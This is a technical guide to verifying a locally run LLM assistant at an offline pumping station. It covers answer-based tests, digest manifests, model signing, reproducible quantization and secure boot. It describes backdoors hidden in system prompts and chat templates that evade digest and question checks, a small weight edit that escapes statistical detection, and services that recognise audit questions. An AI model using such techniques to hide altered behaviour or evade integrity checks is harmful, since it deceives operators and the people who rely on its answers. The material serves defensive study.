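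The tasks in the main study were synthetic, but the pattern also appeared on two public benchmarks. On a test of calling software functions, the tampered systems averaged 99.9% and the clean one scored 100%. On school mathematics, the tampered systems averaged 27.6% and the clean one scored 27.7%. A third benchmark had only 16 multi-step banking tasks, so it adds little evidence. The models that ran the tasks had between 1.5 and 20 billion weights, which suits the pumping station, but the results may not carry over to much larger systems.

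### How many questions would be enough

Su and colleagues also prove a limit on any test that looks only at answers. The limit depends on the output shift, ε, which measures how much the tampering changes the answers to the kind of question the tester asks. For each question, the difference between the answer probabilities before and after the tampering ranges from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if the two systems never give the same answer. The output shift is the average of this difference over all questions. If a trigger phrase always changes the answer and nothing else does, ε is the share of questions that contain the phrase.

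A test's advantage is the probability that it raises an alarm on the tampered system minus the probability that it raises one on the clean system. A perfect test has an advantage of 100%, and tossing a coin has an advantage of zero. With N randomly chosen questions, the theorem states that

advantage ≤ N × ε.

Each question adds at most ε, the probability that it contains a trigger, to the chance of telling the systems apart. If a trigger occurs once in 10,000 questions, then 1,000 questions add at most 1,000 × 0.0001, or 10%. A test that never raises false alarms would therefore miss this tampering at least nine times out of ten.

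The next table compares the limit with the actual chance of meeting such a trigger at least once. The times assume 50 seconds per answer, as on the Raspberry Pi 5.

| Questions asked | Limit on the advantage | Chance of meeting the trigger | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% | 14 hours |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 6 days |
| 30,000 | 100% | 95% | 17 days |

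If the tester's questions never contain the trigger, ε is zero and no number of questions will reveal the tampering. A digest comparison involves no sampling, so it detects a change to a listed file no matter how rarely the change affects an answer.

The theorem also has a more encouraging half. When ε is above zero, there is a test that is wrong with probability at most δ, using

N = (2 / ε²) × ln(2 / δ)

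questions. For an error rate of 5%, a change with an output shift of one-tenth requires 738 questions, which would take the station about ten hours. The same formula gives roughly 738 million questions for the rare trigger, far more than the 30,000 in the table. It is so much higher because it also allows for changes that only make some answers a little more frequent, which are harder to establish than an answer the clean system would never give. Both figures assume that the tester knows what to look for. A believable but wrong torque figure reveals nothing to somebody who doesn't have the right one.

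The proof assumes that the tester draws questions at random. A tester who suspects a particular trigger can try it directly, but an intruder can choose any phrase as the trigger.

In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues added a hidden instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when a trigger appeared. On the ordinary tasks, the altered Qwen2.5-7B always made the same decisions as the original. With the trigger, it gave harmful output on 47 of 58 questions (81.0%). The rate was 48.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. The team interprets this as harm rising with capability, but three models from two families are limited evidence.

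They are also wrong to treat the matching decisions as proof that ε was zero. An extra instruction can change the wording of an answer without changing the decision, and a test that compared exact wording might have detected the difference. The digest of the system prompt changed whether or not the answers did, so comparing digests revealed the tampering.

### What the digests missed and what they flagged needlessly

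The manifest in DIB-Bench did not list the chat template. When Su and colleagues moved the hidden instruction from the system prompt to the template, every listed digest still matched and every decision on the ordinary tasks stayed the same. Neither comparing the listed digests nor testing with ordinary questions would have detected the change. With the trigger, 50 of the 58 questions (86.2%) produced harmful output.

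The digest comparison missed changes outside the manifest even when their effects were obvious. A template instruction without a trigger changed 77.5% of the answers, and raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed 33.3%. The utility's sample manifest would catch all three changes because it covers the template and the sampling settings.

The opposite error also occurred when the digest comparison failed two systems whose decisions had all stayed the same. In one run, the team had reworded the system prompt without changing its meaning, and in another it had installed a minor update to a software library. A development team that edits its prompts every day would find such alarms tiresome, but they should be rare at the pumping station, where the prompt changes only with a new release. Separate digests for each part narrow the search after an alarm. In the main study, the mismatch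 was always in the part that the team had altered.

All these results apply only if the manifest is genuine and no intruder has replaced the checking program. Su and colleagues say that their study does not cover an attacker who can forge the manifest.

Test questions do not depend on that program, which is a reason to keep some, but an intruder with this much control can cheat on them too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest online service could recognise known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Similarly, an intruder at the station could store the right answers to the utility's fixed list of questions. A visiting inspector should therefore bring new questions each time.

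### What test questions can still find

Test questions work well for detecting large downgrades. When Su and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with a version less than a quarter of its size, acceptance fell to 85.6% under the standard rules and 38.3% under the strict ones. Questions are less reliable for detecting a swap between models of similar ability. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B raised the score from 92.8% to 100%, so a utility that looked only at the score might have seen the swap as an improvement.

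Asking the model questions can also expose mistakes in releases the utility itself has signed, such as a wrong threshold in the moderation layer. In the earlier example of an edited threshold, asking how to run the pump with its safety cut-out disabled would have revealed the problem immediately. The utility should include a few messages like this, with scores close to the threshold, in its test after every installation.

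Subtler changes to the weights are hard to detect from the text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 training examples per version. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The tests in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also failed to reliably detect 8-bit copies of a Gemma and a Mistral model. The paper's own test was better at detecting hidden prompts that told a model to ignore its rules, and it outperformed two other methods in all six comparisons. Such prompts can affect many answers, so ε is larger.

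#### Comparing probabilities instead of text

An operator who runs the model can examine its probabilities as well as its text. Before the model picks each token, which is a word or part of a word, it computes a probability for every possible choice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made 58 altered variants of each of five models, sent them the letter "x", and compared the average log probabilities of the first token of the reply with those of the original model.

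This method scored 0.915 at separating altered from unaltered models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test with 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and a statistical comparison of longer texts scored 0.670. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it was much worse at detecting changes made with small adapters, which alter the model far less for the same number of steps.

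When a test uses only the model's text output, the choice of question matters a lot. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most probable token, so a small change in the weights usually leaves the answer to an ordinary question the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses questions for which two tokens are almost tied, so even a tiny change can alter which one the model picks.

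Comparing probabilities could expose a backdoor in the weights before anyone uses its trigger, because retraining usually shifts the probabilities a little for every question. The comparison would not expose the altered templates of Fogel and colleagues, which leave the model's input, and so its probabilities, unchanged until the trigger phrase appears.

These comparisons should be easier at the pumping station than over the internet. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several online services at temperature zero, and the answers never exactly matched those of the same model on their own machines. Differences in hardware and software can cause such mismatches, as can other customers' requests being processed at the same time. A station that answers one question at a time, on fixed hardware and software, avoids most of this variation. The utility could record the probabilities for a few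 dozen prompts on an identical machine and check whether the station's match exactly.

#### Identifying the model by its answers

Behavioural fingerprinting tries to identify a model from its answers to a fixed set of prompts. Su and colleagues tested this with 40 prompts and three possible models, and named the right one 76.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Two models, one more than four times the size of the other, gave identical answers to 37.5% of the prompts. The fingerprint also provided no information about the other five parts of the system, since changing them does not change the model.

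Newer methods do better. In *DistDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) identified the right model out of 115 in 81.29% of cases by finding the closest stored fingerprint, and in 89.93% with a trained classifier. Each identification used 80 answers, which would take the station a little over an hour. Changing the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 shifted a fingerprint about as much as switching to another model in the same family. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reports that refusal policies and different system prompts can also disturb a fingerprint.

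The more serious limitation for detecting tampering is that Hu and colleagues tested only models already on their list. A tampered copy would not be on the list, so the method would assign it to the closest known model, probably the original. Some fingerprints are also designed to tolerate small changes, so that they still match a model after minor updates.

A tool from Cisco compares the weights themselves but has the same limitation. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, it correctly judged whether two models had a common origin in 96.4% of 111 pairs. It counts fine-tuned and quantized copies as related. The utility can use it to check whether a download belongs to the stated model family, but not to rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored copy belongs to the same family.

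### A watermark that protected hardware checks

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a model's internal layers, built for device makers who want to stop resellers from replacing the model that comes with a device. It relies on a protected area of the processor that ordinary software cannot alter. On Arm chips this area usually has only 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory, too little for a language model, so the system uses virtualisation to expand the memory to 512 megabytes and checks a few layers at a time.

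Before shipping the device, the maker slightly adjusts the weights in every layer so that, when the layer processes secret sample texts, a secret calculation on its output produces a fixed pattern of bits. The patterns average 20 bits per layer. The maker also stores each layer's input for those samples, so the device can check any layer without running the earlier ones.

While the model is in use, a timer in the protected area starts a check every 100 tokens. The device picks a few layers at random, copies them into the protected area, runs them on 16 of the samples and reads off the bits. If any bit is wrong, the device blocks the model and resets itself.

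All the marked layers in six models passed, at both 4-bit and 8-bit precision. Without the watermark, the same models produced between 55% and 81% of the right bits, and none of their layers passed. Average accuracy on standard tests changed by 0.15% or less. The checks made generation 9.3% slower for 4-bit models and 8.3% slower for 8-bit ones. Running the whole model inside the protected area would have made it 473% and 626% slower, respectively.

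Since each check covers only some of the layers, an altered layer can escape for a while. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and the device checks four at a time. If someone has altered four layers, one check misses all of them with probability

C(32, 4) / C(36, 4) = 35,960 / 58,905 ≈ 0.61,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of n. Over 1,000 tokens the device makes ten checks, and the chance of missing the change every time falls to 0.61^10, or about 0.7%. If only one layer is different, a single check misses it with probability 8/9, and ten checks miss it 31% of the time. A short answer could also reach the technician before the first check finds anything.

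These odds assume that an altered layer always fails its check. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, four fine-tuned layers failed, as did every layer of a fully fine-tuned model. But the check is still a behavioural test, run on single layers with a few samples. Zhang and colleagues did not test a backdoor that barely changes a layer's output on ordinary text, and a layer with such a backdoor might still produce the right bits.

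AttestLLM would be of limited use to the utility. It covers only the weights, so an altered template or moderation threshold would pass. It also relies on the operating system to report which areas of memory hold the model, so it cannot protect against an insider with administrator rights. An operator with suitable hardware could have the protected area compute a digest of each copied layer and compare it with a signed value. This would detect a change to any bit of that layer without requiring the maker to modify the weights first.

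## Accepting a publisher's model and signing your own release

Comparing digests protects the pumping station only if the utility approved sound files in the first place. The utility's model comes from a publisher on the internet, in a form too large for the station's computer. Staff at head office have to check it, shrink it and combine it with the other parts of the release. They can do this on a connected machine, in seven steps:

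1. Download a fixed version of the publisher's model.
2. Verify the publisher's signature.
3. Inspect the files and test the model.
4. Convert the weights to a quantized file, and test again.
5. Assemble the complete release and write its manifest.
6. Sign the manifest with the utility's own key.
7. Package the release for transfer, and check the package on a second machine.

The station then needs to trust only the utility's key and never has to judge a publisher's signature.

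The utility should download the model by its revision identifier, which always refers to the same files, and record that identifier. Download addresses often contain a name such as "main" instead, which the repository's owner can point at different files at any time. The utility can also compute the digests as the data arrives. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* reports that hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

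### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

If the publisher signs its models, it probably uses the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), the list of files with a single signature described earlier. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how the signing tool builds it. The tool writes the list as a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for signed records of how software was made. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature into one envelope. It then adds what a verifier needs, such as a certificate, and saves everything next to the model as a file called a bundle.

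To verify the model, the tool checks the signature on the statement, recomputes the files' digests and compares them with those in the statement. Red Hat tried this on an IBM Granite model with two billion weights. The check succeeded on the original folder and failed after someone deleted one small configuration file, with the message "Signature mismatch". The message doesn't identify the missing file, so the tool would have to compare the digests one by one to find it.

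Signers can identify themselves in several ways. A signer can publish a plain public key, but the verifier then has to learn from another source whose key it is. A certificate, issued by a certificate authority, ties the key to a name and an expiry date. The organisation can act as its own certificate authority. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, ties the signature to an online account. The signer logs in, receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes, signs, and discards the key. A public log records the signing.

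All of these methods require the verifier to know in advance which signer to expect. The bundle may contain a public key or certificate, but a forger can substitute their own. The utility must therefore check against a key from its trust store or, with Sigstore, against a named account and login service. If it accepted any valid Sigstore signature, anyone with an email address could sign its model.

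#### Who signs, and with which version

The chip maker NVIDIA has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run the open-source checking tool. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the certificate comes from the same online service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace both, so the utility should confirm the certificate with NVIDIA by another route and keep its own copy. NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the tool itself when installing it.

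One catalogue page in that article shows a "Signed" badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature identifies the publisher of this copy and does not cover anything that happened before NVIDIA signed it. Cisco's *models dont have passports* (2026) makes the same distinction for models in general, since a publisher's name does not necessarily identify everything a model was made from.

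IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. IBM's instructions list the expected account and IBM's login service. They also tell users to fully download the large weight files before verifying them, because a copy made with the version-control program Git may contain only small placeholders for those files. A failed check can therefore mean an incomplete download, and the utility should rule that out before reporting possible tampering.

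*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 of the tool, which came out in April 2025. The command in IBM's instructions installs version 1.1.1, although the sentence above it gives the version as 1.0.1. The verification command also differs between published examples. The utility should keep a copy of the version it used so that it can repeat the check years later.

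### Checking a Sigstore signature without a network

*Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, describes verifiers consulting the public log during the check. An isolated machine doesn't need to consult the log if the bundle contains the right evidence. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer uploads the certificate and a proof of the log entry with the model, so users can verify the signature at any time.

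The proof works because the log is a tree of digests. Each entry has a digest, and the log hashes neighbouring digests together in pairs, level by level, until a single digest covers the entire log. The log's operator signs that final digest. To prove that an entry is in the log, the bundle only has to include the neighbouring digest at each level, about 30 of them for a log with a billion entries. The offline machine uses these to recompute the final digest and checks the operator's signature on it.

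The bundle also needs a trustworthy timestamp, signed by the log or by a separate time service, to show that the signer's certificate was valid when it was used. The certificate expires minutes after the signing, so it is always out of date by the time the utility checks it.

Finally, the machine needs the trusted root, a file containing the certificates of Sigstore's certificate authority and the public keys of the log and the time service, each with its validity dates. A connected machine refreshes this file automatically. An offline machine has only the copy it was given, which can become outdated.

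Suppose a site stores the trusted root in October 2026 and never refreshes it. A model signed in September 2026 will still pass in 2029, because the old keys were valid on the date in the timestamp. If Sigstore switches to a new log key in 2027, a genuine model whose log entry is signed with the new key will fail, because the stored root doesn't include that key. Staff will see these failures and may get used to ignoring them.

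A withdrawn key is more dangerous. If Sigstore discovers in 2028 that someone has stolen one of its keys, it will remove the key from the trusted root or shorten its validity. A site using its old copy of the trusted root will still accept signatures made with that key and log the checks as successful. An offline machine also can't search the public log for models that someone has signed in the publisher's name without permission.

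The utility avoids most of this by checking publishers' signatures at head office and refreshing the trusted root each time. It should keep the bundle, the trusted root it used and the result of the check in its records, so that an auditor can repeat the check as it was originally done.

### Provenance before behaviour

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, October 2026) introduced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on how organisations should handle open-weight models. Help Net Security reports that the paper advises organisations to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the publisher released. They should test the model afterwards, because testing can only show how the file behaves. If a model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an open risk.

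Verifying the file before testing also saves time, because test results apply to a particular set of bytes. If the utility tests a model for a week and then discovers that it had the wrong file, it has wasted that week. Results from a verified file hold for every copy with the same digest.

If a model is unsigned, the utility should do more than record an open risk. It can download the files by revision from the publisher's own repository, download them again from another network, and compare the digests. This would expose tampering on one of the two routes. It would not help if someone had taken over the publisher's account, and the utility should record this limit.

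A signature does not rule out harmful training. Help Net Security quotes F5 Labs researchers, who point out that most publishers of open-weight models do not disclose their training data, that nobody guarantees the integrity of the training process, and that a model may include special fine-tuning for reasons its users cannot see.

The objection is a valid reason not to stop at the signature, and the two companies don't recommend stopping there. Their paper also calls for continued monitoring after deployment and layered controls such as output moderation and human oversight. The harder problem is that the tests in step 3 are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the utility still has to trust the publisher to some degree. It can limit the consequences by giving the assistant no control over the pumps and requiring technicians to confirm critical figures in the manual.

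Step 3 still catches a lot. Staff compare the chat template with the publisher's original and look for unexplained files. They should also refuse weights in Pickle, an older format that can run code when loaded. F5 Labs warns that the hosting site's scans do not guarantee that such files are safe. Shared tools now exist for the behavioural tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA launched one set, Model Risk Bench, on 1 December 2026. It includes evaluations and extra training to reduce the risks they find. If the utility uses that training, the weights change and the publisher's signature no longer applies to them.

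### Conversion breaks the link to the publisher

Quantizing the model has the same effect. The publisher signed the full-size weights, and the station will run a much smaller file with a different digest. The signature is still valid for the original, but it cannot show that the smaller file is a faithful conversion. If the publisher offers a signed quantized file, the utility should use that. Otherwise it has three choices.

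| Choice | Whom the utility has to trust | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Convert in-house | The publisher, its own staff and its build machine | The signature on the source, and the conversion by repeating it |
| Use a third party's conversion | The publisher and the converter | Only that the file is the one the converter released |
| Use a third party's conversion with a signed build record | The publisher, and the converter until someone repeats the work | The conversion, if the record is complete |

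Many people who run models locally make the second choice, because ready-made files are easy to download. A signature from the converter would not solve the problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can produce a valid signature for a backdoored file. Somebody has to convert the original again and compare the results.

#### Can anyone repeat a conversion?

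This idea works well for ordinary software. In a practice called reproducible builds, volunteers recompile programs from the source code and check that they get the same bytes. In tests that deliberately varied the build conditions, over 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system came out identical.

Liu and Tsai investigated whether quantized models are published with the information needed to repeat their conversion. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a usable file. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. None of the 198 recorded the environment the converter ran in, such as the compiler and its settings. The GGUF format has no field for this, and only 19 of the accompanying descriptions gave the llama.cpp release.

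The zero refers only to records; some of these files can still be reproduced by trial and error. Liu and Tsai took four Qwen models from one prolific converter, each in a 4-bit and an 8-bit version. Following only the published descriptions, they reproduced one of the eight files, an 8-bit one. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor.

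One missing detail was the exact recipe. A label such as Q4_K_M means that most of the weights have four bits, but the converter can store some tensors at higher precision, and the label doesn't specify which. The same problem appeared with a Granite model. Only 263 of its 363 tensors matched when Liu and Tsai followed the label, but all 363 matched after they copied the recipe from the finished file.

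The other detail was a compiler setting that controls rounding. A processor can compute a × b + c in two steps, rounding after each, or in one step, rounding once. For example, when computing 1.2 × 1.4 + 0.06 with two significant digits, the two-step method rounds 1.68 to 1.7, adds 0.06 to get 1.76, and rounds that to 1.8. The one-step method rounds the exact result, 1.74, to 1.7. During quantization, such differences can change the scale of a block of weights and then the block's stored weights. Liu and Tsai switched off the one-step method and got identical files from a PC and an Apple computer for all four formats they compared. The change had no measurable effect on quality in their test of one small model, but as of September 2026 it was not the default in llama.cpp.

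The file that never matched was the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size and precision as the utility's. The converter had used an older release of llama.cpp, whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set. The best of six attempts matched 170 of 339 tensors. A utility that downloaded this file could not establish whether it was an honest conversion.

#### Why "almost the same" is not enough

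Accepting a repeated conversion that differs slightly from the published file can let tampering go undetected. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering such a tolerance would hide. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, rounding differences alone changed 0.22% of the 4-bit weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Random tampering usually causes larger changes, so a statistical test can distinguish the two, but only above a certain amount of tampering. If the verifier has to allow for several possible build environments, about two million small edits can pass as rounding.

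A targeted edit can do damage with far fewer changes. By slightly changing the stored values for a single word, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Each change was too small for their statistics to detect. The same method failed on one of their three test sentences. An exact comparison would have caught the edit every time.

Checking a random sample of the file isn't a good shortcut either. The format groups weights into blocks of 256, so a model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If someone has altered m blocks and the utility checks a share f of them, its chance of finding at least one altered block is approximately

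1 − (1 − f)^m.

Checking a random 1% of the blocks has a 63% chance of detecting tampering if 100 blocks were altered, but a 1% chance if one was. Repeating the full conversion finds any change and takes little more effort than downloading the original.

#### Converting in-house

The evidence favours the first choice for an organisation with one or two models. When Liu and Tsai repeated a conversion with the same program on the same machine, they got the same digest every time, in 16 configurations with ten runs each. The utility can have a second person repeat the conversion on a second machine. If the digests differ, the utility has a reason to stop before it signs, because one of the machines may have a different setting or somebody may have interfered with it.

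For this comparison to work, both people have to use the same folder names and the same calibration file. The conversion program writes the calibration file's location into the finished model, so different folder names change the whole-file digest. The calibration file, called an importance matrix, records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text, and the program uses it to decide which weights to store more precisely. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original, and using the new version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Leaving out the importance matrix avoids the problem but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

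The utility should write down everything that went into the conversion. With invented and shortened digests, the record for the sample release might look like this:

```
Source:        publisher's weights, revision 3f9a1c2
Signature:     publisher's, valid when checked on 2026-09-21
16-bit file:   4be7201d
Calibration:   importance matrix, 90c3fa65
Recipe:        Q4_K_M, type of each tensor in recipe.txt, 17d8be42
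Program:       llama.cpp b10448, llama-quantize e5610a9f
Build:         gcc 15, x86-64, one-step rounding off
Output:        model/assistant-7b-q4.gguf, 9c41e7d2
Repeat:        second person, second machine, 9c41e7d2
```

The release manifest contains the output digest, so an auditor can trace the weights from the station back to the publisher. The middle step, converting the publisher's format to a 16-bit GGUF file, also appears to be repeatable. Liu and Tsai reproduced it exactly for the one model they tried.

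#### What a signed build record adds

A converter can publish the same information as a signed statement. The in-toto framework defines how to link the digests of a step's inputs to the digest of its output. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build process resists tampering and defines a format for records of where software came from. At its higher levels, the build service creates and signs the record, so an individual developer cannot simply make one up.

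According to Liu and Tsai, SLSA's format already has places for the calibration file and the build settings, but converters don't have to fill them in. They propose making these entries mandatory for quantized models. Independent parties would then repeat conversions and publish the results in a public log that ordinary users could rely on. Until converters adopt something similar, few people can check whether a signed record is true. Signing is still better than nothing, because a converter who signs a false record leaves evidence of having done so.

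None of this helps if the publisher's weights are the problem. Liu and Tsai cite earlier attacks in which someone prepares full-precision weights that behave well until a user quantizes them. An honest conversion then carries out the attack, and repeating the conversion doesn't reveal this because the digest is the same every time. The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper describes a more ordinary risk, that compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its performance on its usual tasks. The utility therefore has to test the 4-bit file itself, and should include requests the model ought to refuse as well as questions about pumps.

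### Assembling and signing the release

Once the weights are final, staff put all the assistant's parts into one folder, start it from there on a machine like the station's, and repeat the tests on the complete system. Then they write the manifest. Any later change, even to a comma in the system prompt, requires a new manifest and a new signature.

The OMS tool signs whatever is in the folder, so the utility can use it for the whole release. That includes the software libraries, which current checks ignore, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). Maruseac and colleagues describe an optional section of the format for extra fields, but the tools did not yet support it in June 2025. The utility can instead put the version number and expiry date in a small file in the folder, where the signature covers them too.

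Before signing, a second person should compare the new manifest with the previous one. If release 14 corrects the system prompt, the digests of the prompt file and the file with the version number should change. If the digest of the moderation classifier has also changed, someone has to explain why. The comparison takes a few minutes and needs no special skill. It is the last chance to notice an unexplained change before the release is signed, after which signature checks will accept it.

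Sigstore recommends its own service as the default for signing models. For a station with no network, a plain key or a certificate from the utility's own authority is better, because the station then doesn't have to keep an outside service's trusted root up to date. The utility gives up the public log, which would help it notice signatures it never made. A register at head office that records the date, the digest and the two people responsible for each signature partly replaces the log. The register won't reveal a signature made with a stolen key, so protecting the key matters more.

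### One package with a bill of materials

You could distribute the release as an ordinary archive with its signature alongside it. Organisations that already run their software in containers can use the same format for models. A container image consists of layers, and a manifest lists the digest of each one. The manifest's own digest identifies the complete image, so a single value can identify the weights, prompts, moderation layer and software together. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes two projects, ModelPack and KitOps, that set out how to arrange a model inside such a package.

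The utility has to refer to the image by its digest, because anyone who can write to the image store can attach a label such as "release-14" to something else. An image doesn't include what the machine supplies when it starts the container, including launch options, environment variables and folders from outside the container. The signed release should include these too, or the start-up program has to refuse them.

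A bill of materials lists the components of a release with their origins, versions and licences. It shows things that digests can't, such as which stations use a library with a newly discovered fault. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) demonstrated a container cluster with no outside connection that also used the bill to decide what may run. Sixteen container images, the admission rules and all the signatures entered the cluster as a single signed file. The cluster then refused a model with a valid signature from the trusted key because the model's bill of materials declared a licence that the site didn't allow.

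Mikhalev's automated test tries to load seven models on every run. One is acceptable and must load. Each of the others breaks a rule, for instance by having no signature, a stranger's signature or no bill of materials, and the cluster must refuse it for the right reason. The utility should also be tested with models it must refuse, because a check that has never refused anything may not be working. However, the demonstration is one engineer's project, and its licence check relies on what the author of the bill of materials wrote down.

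Signing the outer file also lets an offline station reject a bad package before unpacking it, which matters because unpacking programs have faults of their own. After copying the package to the USB drive, staff at head office should read it back from the drive, compare the digest and install it on a spare machine. These checks can catch an interrupted copy, which is much more common than an attack, before the drive goes to the pumping station.

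### What local runners check by themselves

This work is wasted if the program that runs the model doesn't check the signature. Three common programs are llama.cpp; Ollama, which makes it easier to download and manage models; and Docker Model Runner, which treats models like container images. The table describes how their 2025 versions behaved.

| Program | When it downloads a model | When it loads a stored model |
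|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Does not check a publisher's signature | Checks that the file has a valid structure and, on request, that it contains no invalid numbers |
| Ollama | Compares each file with a SHA-256 digest in an unsigned manifest | Does not compute the digests again |
| Docker Model Runner | Identifies the parts of a model by digest, as with container images | Does not check a publisher's signature |

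These digests help detect damaged downloads. Ollama's manifest covers the template, system prompt and sampling settings as well as the weights. But an intruder can rewrite an unsigned manifest along with the files. If someone imports a model from a USB drive, Ollama computes the digest from the file it receives, so a tampered file also gets a matching digest.

Larger systems have a similar gap. In July 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found that producers had begun to sign models, but operators of serving platforms still had to manually set up checks on downloads. The paper's proposed fix for one such platform was still under review.

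Local runners change from month to month, so the utility should test the version it intends to install. Staff copy the release to a spare machine, change one byte in the middle of the stored weights, and start the assistant. They change the weights because damage to the start of the file might stop any program from loading it. If the assistant starts and answers normally, the runner has not verified the file, and the utility has to check the file itself before the runner loads it.

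## Enforcing the signature from power-on to model loading

Since the runner may not verify the release, the utility installs its own checking program. At every start, this program verifies the signature on the manifest, compares the digests and launches llama.cpp only if they all match. An intruder with administrator rights could replace this program, and even the genuine one is only as reliable as the system it runs on. If the kernel, the core of the operating system, has been altered, it could give the checking program the original weights when it reads the model file and then give llama.cpp different ones, so the genuine program would approve a model that had been tampered with.

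The remedy is to verify each program before it runs, starting from a component that the intruder can't change. Each verified program then verifies the next, until the chain reaches the model files.

### The chain on an ordinary PC

Suppose the station has a small industrial PC that runs Linux. Like nearly all modern PCs, it has UEFI firmware, the built-in software that runs first when the machine starts. The table shows one way to arrange the chain.

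| What starts | What verifies it | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The processor, on PCs that support this | A key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware |
| Boot loader | The firmware | Certificates stored in the firmware |
| Kernel and its options | The firmware or the boot loader | The same certificates, or a key inside the boot loader |
| System image, with the checking program and the trust store | The kernel | A digest in the kernel's signed options |
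| Inference program, model files and the rest of the release | The checking program | The utility's public key in the system image |

If the processor doesn't verify the firmware, the firmware is the root of trust, and anyone who can rewrite it controls every later check.

UEFI Secure Boot covers the boot loader and the kernel. The firmware keeps one list of certificates and digests that it accepts and another of those it rejects. It runs a boot loader only if the accepted list vouches for it and the rejected list does not include it. (The certificates also have expiry dates, which cause trouble on machines that rarely receive updates.)

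Most PCs come with Microsoft's certificates on Secure Boot's accepted list. Microsoft also signs a small first loader for the major Linux distributions so that they start on these PCs. An intruder can therefore start the station's PC from a USB drive containing an ordinary signed copy of Linux and edit the disk. Secure Boot would allow this because every signature is genuine.

The utility can replace these certificates with its own, after which the PC starts only software the utility has signed. It should try this on a spare machine first, since some graphics and network cards contain start-up code signed by Microsoft, which the PC may no longer run. The PC also needs a firmware password, because without one anyone at the keyboard can switch off Secure Boot in the setup menu.

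On Linux installations, the signature often covers the kernel but not the options that the boot loader passes to it or the small set of files that the kernel uses to prepare the disk. An intruder who edits the options can direct the kernel to a different system image. A unified kernel image closes this gap by putting the kernel, the options and those files into one signed file.

### Refusing to start and recording what started

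Secure Boot is a form of verified boot, in which each stage runs the next only if it has a valid signature. In measured boot, each stage runs the next regardless of its signature, but records a digest of it in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or a protected function of the processor that most recent PCs have.

The TPM keeps these records in registers that start at a fixed value when the machine is switched on. No program can write a chosen value into the registers used for start-up. It can only add a digest, and the TPM then computes

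new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ added digest),

where ‖ means that one follows the other. If the firmware adds the digest of the boot loader and the boot loader adds the digest of the kernel, the final value depends on both digests and on their order. An altered kernel leads to a different value. It can't restore the expected one afterwards, because it would have to find a digest that turns the present value into the expected one, and nobody can feasibly do that with SHA-256.

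On a PC, register 0 covers the firmware's own code, register 4 the boot loader, and register 7 the state of Secure Boot and its certificates. If somebody switches off Secure Boot, the machine may start and behave as usual, but register 7 will hold a different value.

The utility has reason to use both measured boot and verified boot. At a station that a technician visits every three months, measured boot alone could leave a tampered system in use for almost that long, because nobody reads the registers between visits. Verified boot stops such a system the same day, but it accepts anything with a valid signature, including last year's kernel. The registers show exactly which kernel started.

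A TPM can also enforce a measurement by itself. The utility encrypts the disk and has the TPM release the decryption key only when chosen registers hold the expected values. A station that starts with an altered kernel then can't read the release at all. Firmware updates change the values too, so staff have to prepare the TPM for the new ones or the station will lock itself out after a legitimate update. (Physical attacks on the chip can also expose such a key.)

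### Attestation with a handheld device

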